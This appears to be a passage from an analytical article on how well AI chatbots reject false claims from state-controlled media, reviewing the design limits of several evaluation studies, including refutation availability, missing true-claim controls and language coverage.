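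Some answers seem to do more than summarize existing fact-checks. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. It may have inferred this from the sources it found or taken it from a fact-check. Researchers could find out which by removing the fact-checks from the search results and asking again.

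NPR's questions also left out true claims, so a chatbot that rejected everything a Chinese, Iranian or Russian outlet published would have had a perfect score. If a chatbot rejects 75% of such outlets' false claims and 5% of their true ones, it is 15 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one. If it rejects 50% of their true claims instead, it is only 1.5 times as likely, and a user learns very little from a rejection.

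The niche questions from Alyukov and colleagues come closest to a test without refutations, because they involved names, figures and places too obscure for anyone to have publicly debunked the claims. Even if all 21 answers that supported a falsehood had been to these five questions, the failure rate on them would have been only 13%. But the researchers recorded only whether an answer supported the claim, so "I could not confirm this" counted the same as a correct rejection. A chatbot that answered the harvest question that way would avoid repeating a falsehood, but the user still wouldn't know whether to expect a bread shortage.

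Over two weeks in February 2026, Shen, Bianchi and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions drawn from same-day BBC reports (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). These claims were too new for fact-checkers to have reviewed, so the chatbots lacked an advantage they have with older claims. However, the study does not test whether chatbots resist official falsehoods, because the BBC, which the relevant governments do not control, had already published the answer to each question.

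Tests in the languages of countries with a controlled press are harder to find. NPR asked its questions in English, and Demos used English, German and French. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used five western European languages, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Waight and colleagues covered languages of countries with a controlled press but measured favourability instead of accuracy. A chatbot that rejects a Russian falsehood in English could well do worse in the language of a country that bans publishing the rebuttal.

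Search can sometimes get around this. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR also interviewed, had cases in which the only refutation of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it and summarized it for him. A farmer who asked about the harvest in his own language might similarly get an answer from an émigré newspaper in another language. But this works only if someone has published a different figure. If the émigré newspaper had closed and no foreign observer had estimated the crop, a search in every language would still find only 10 million tonnes.
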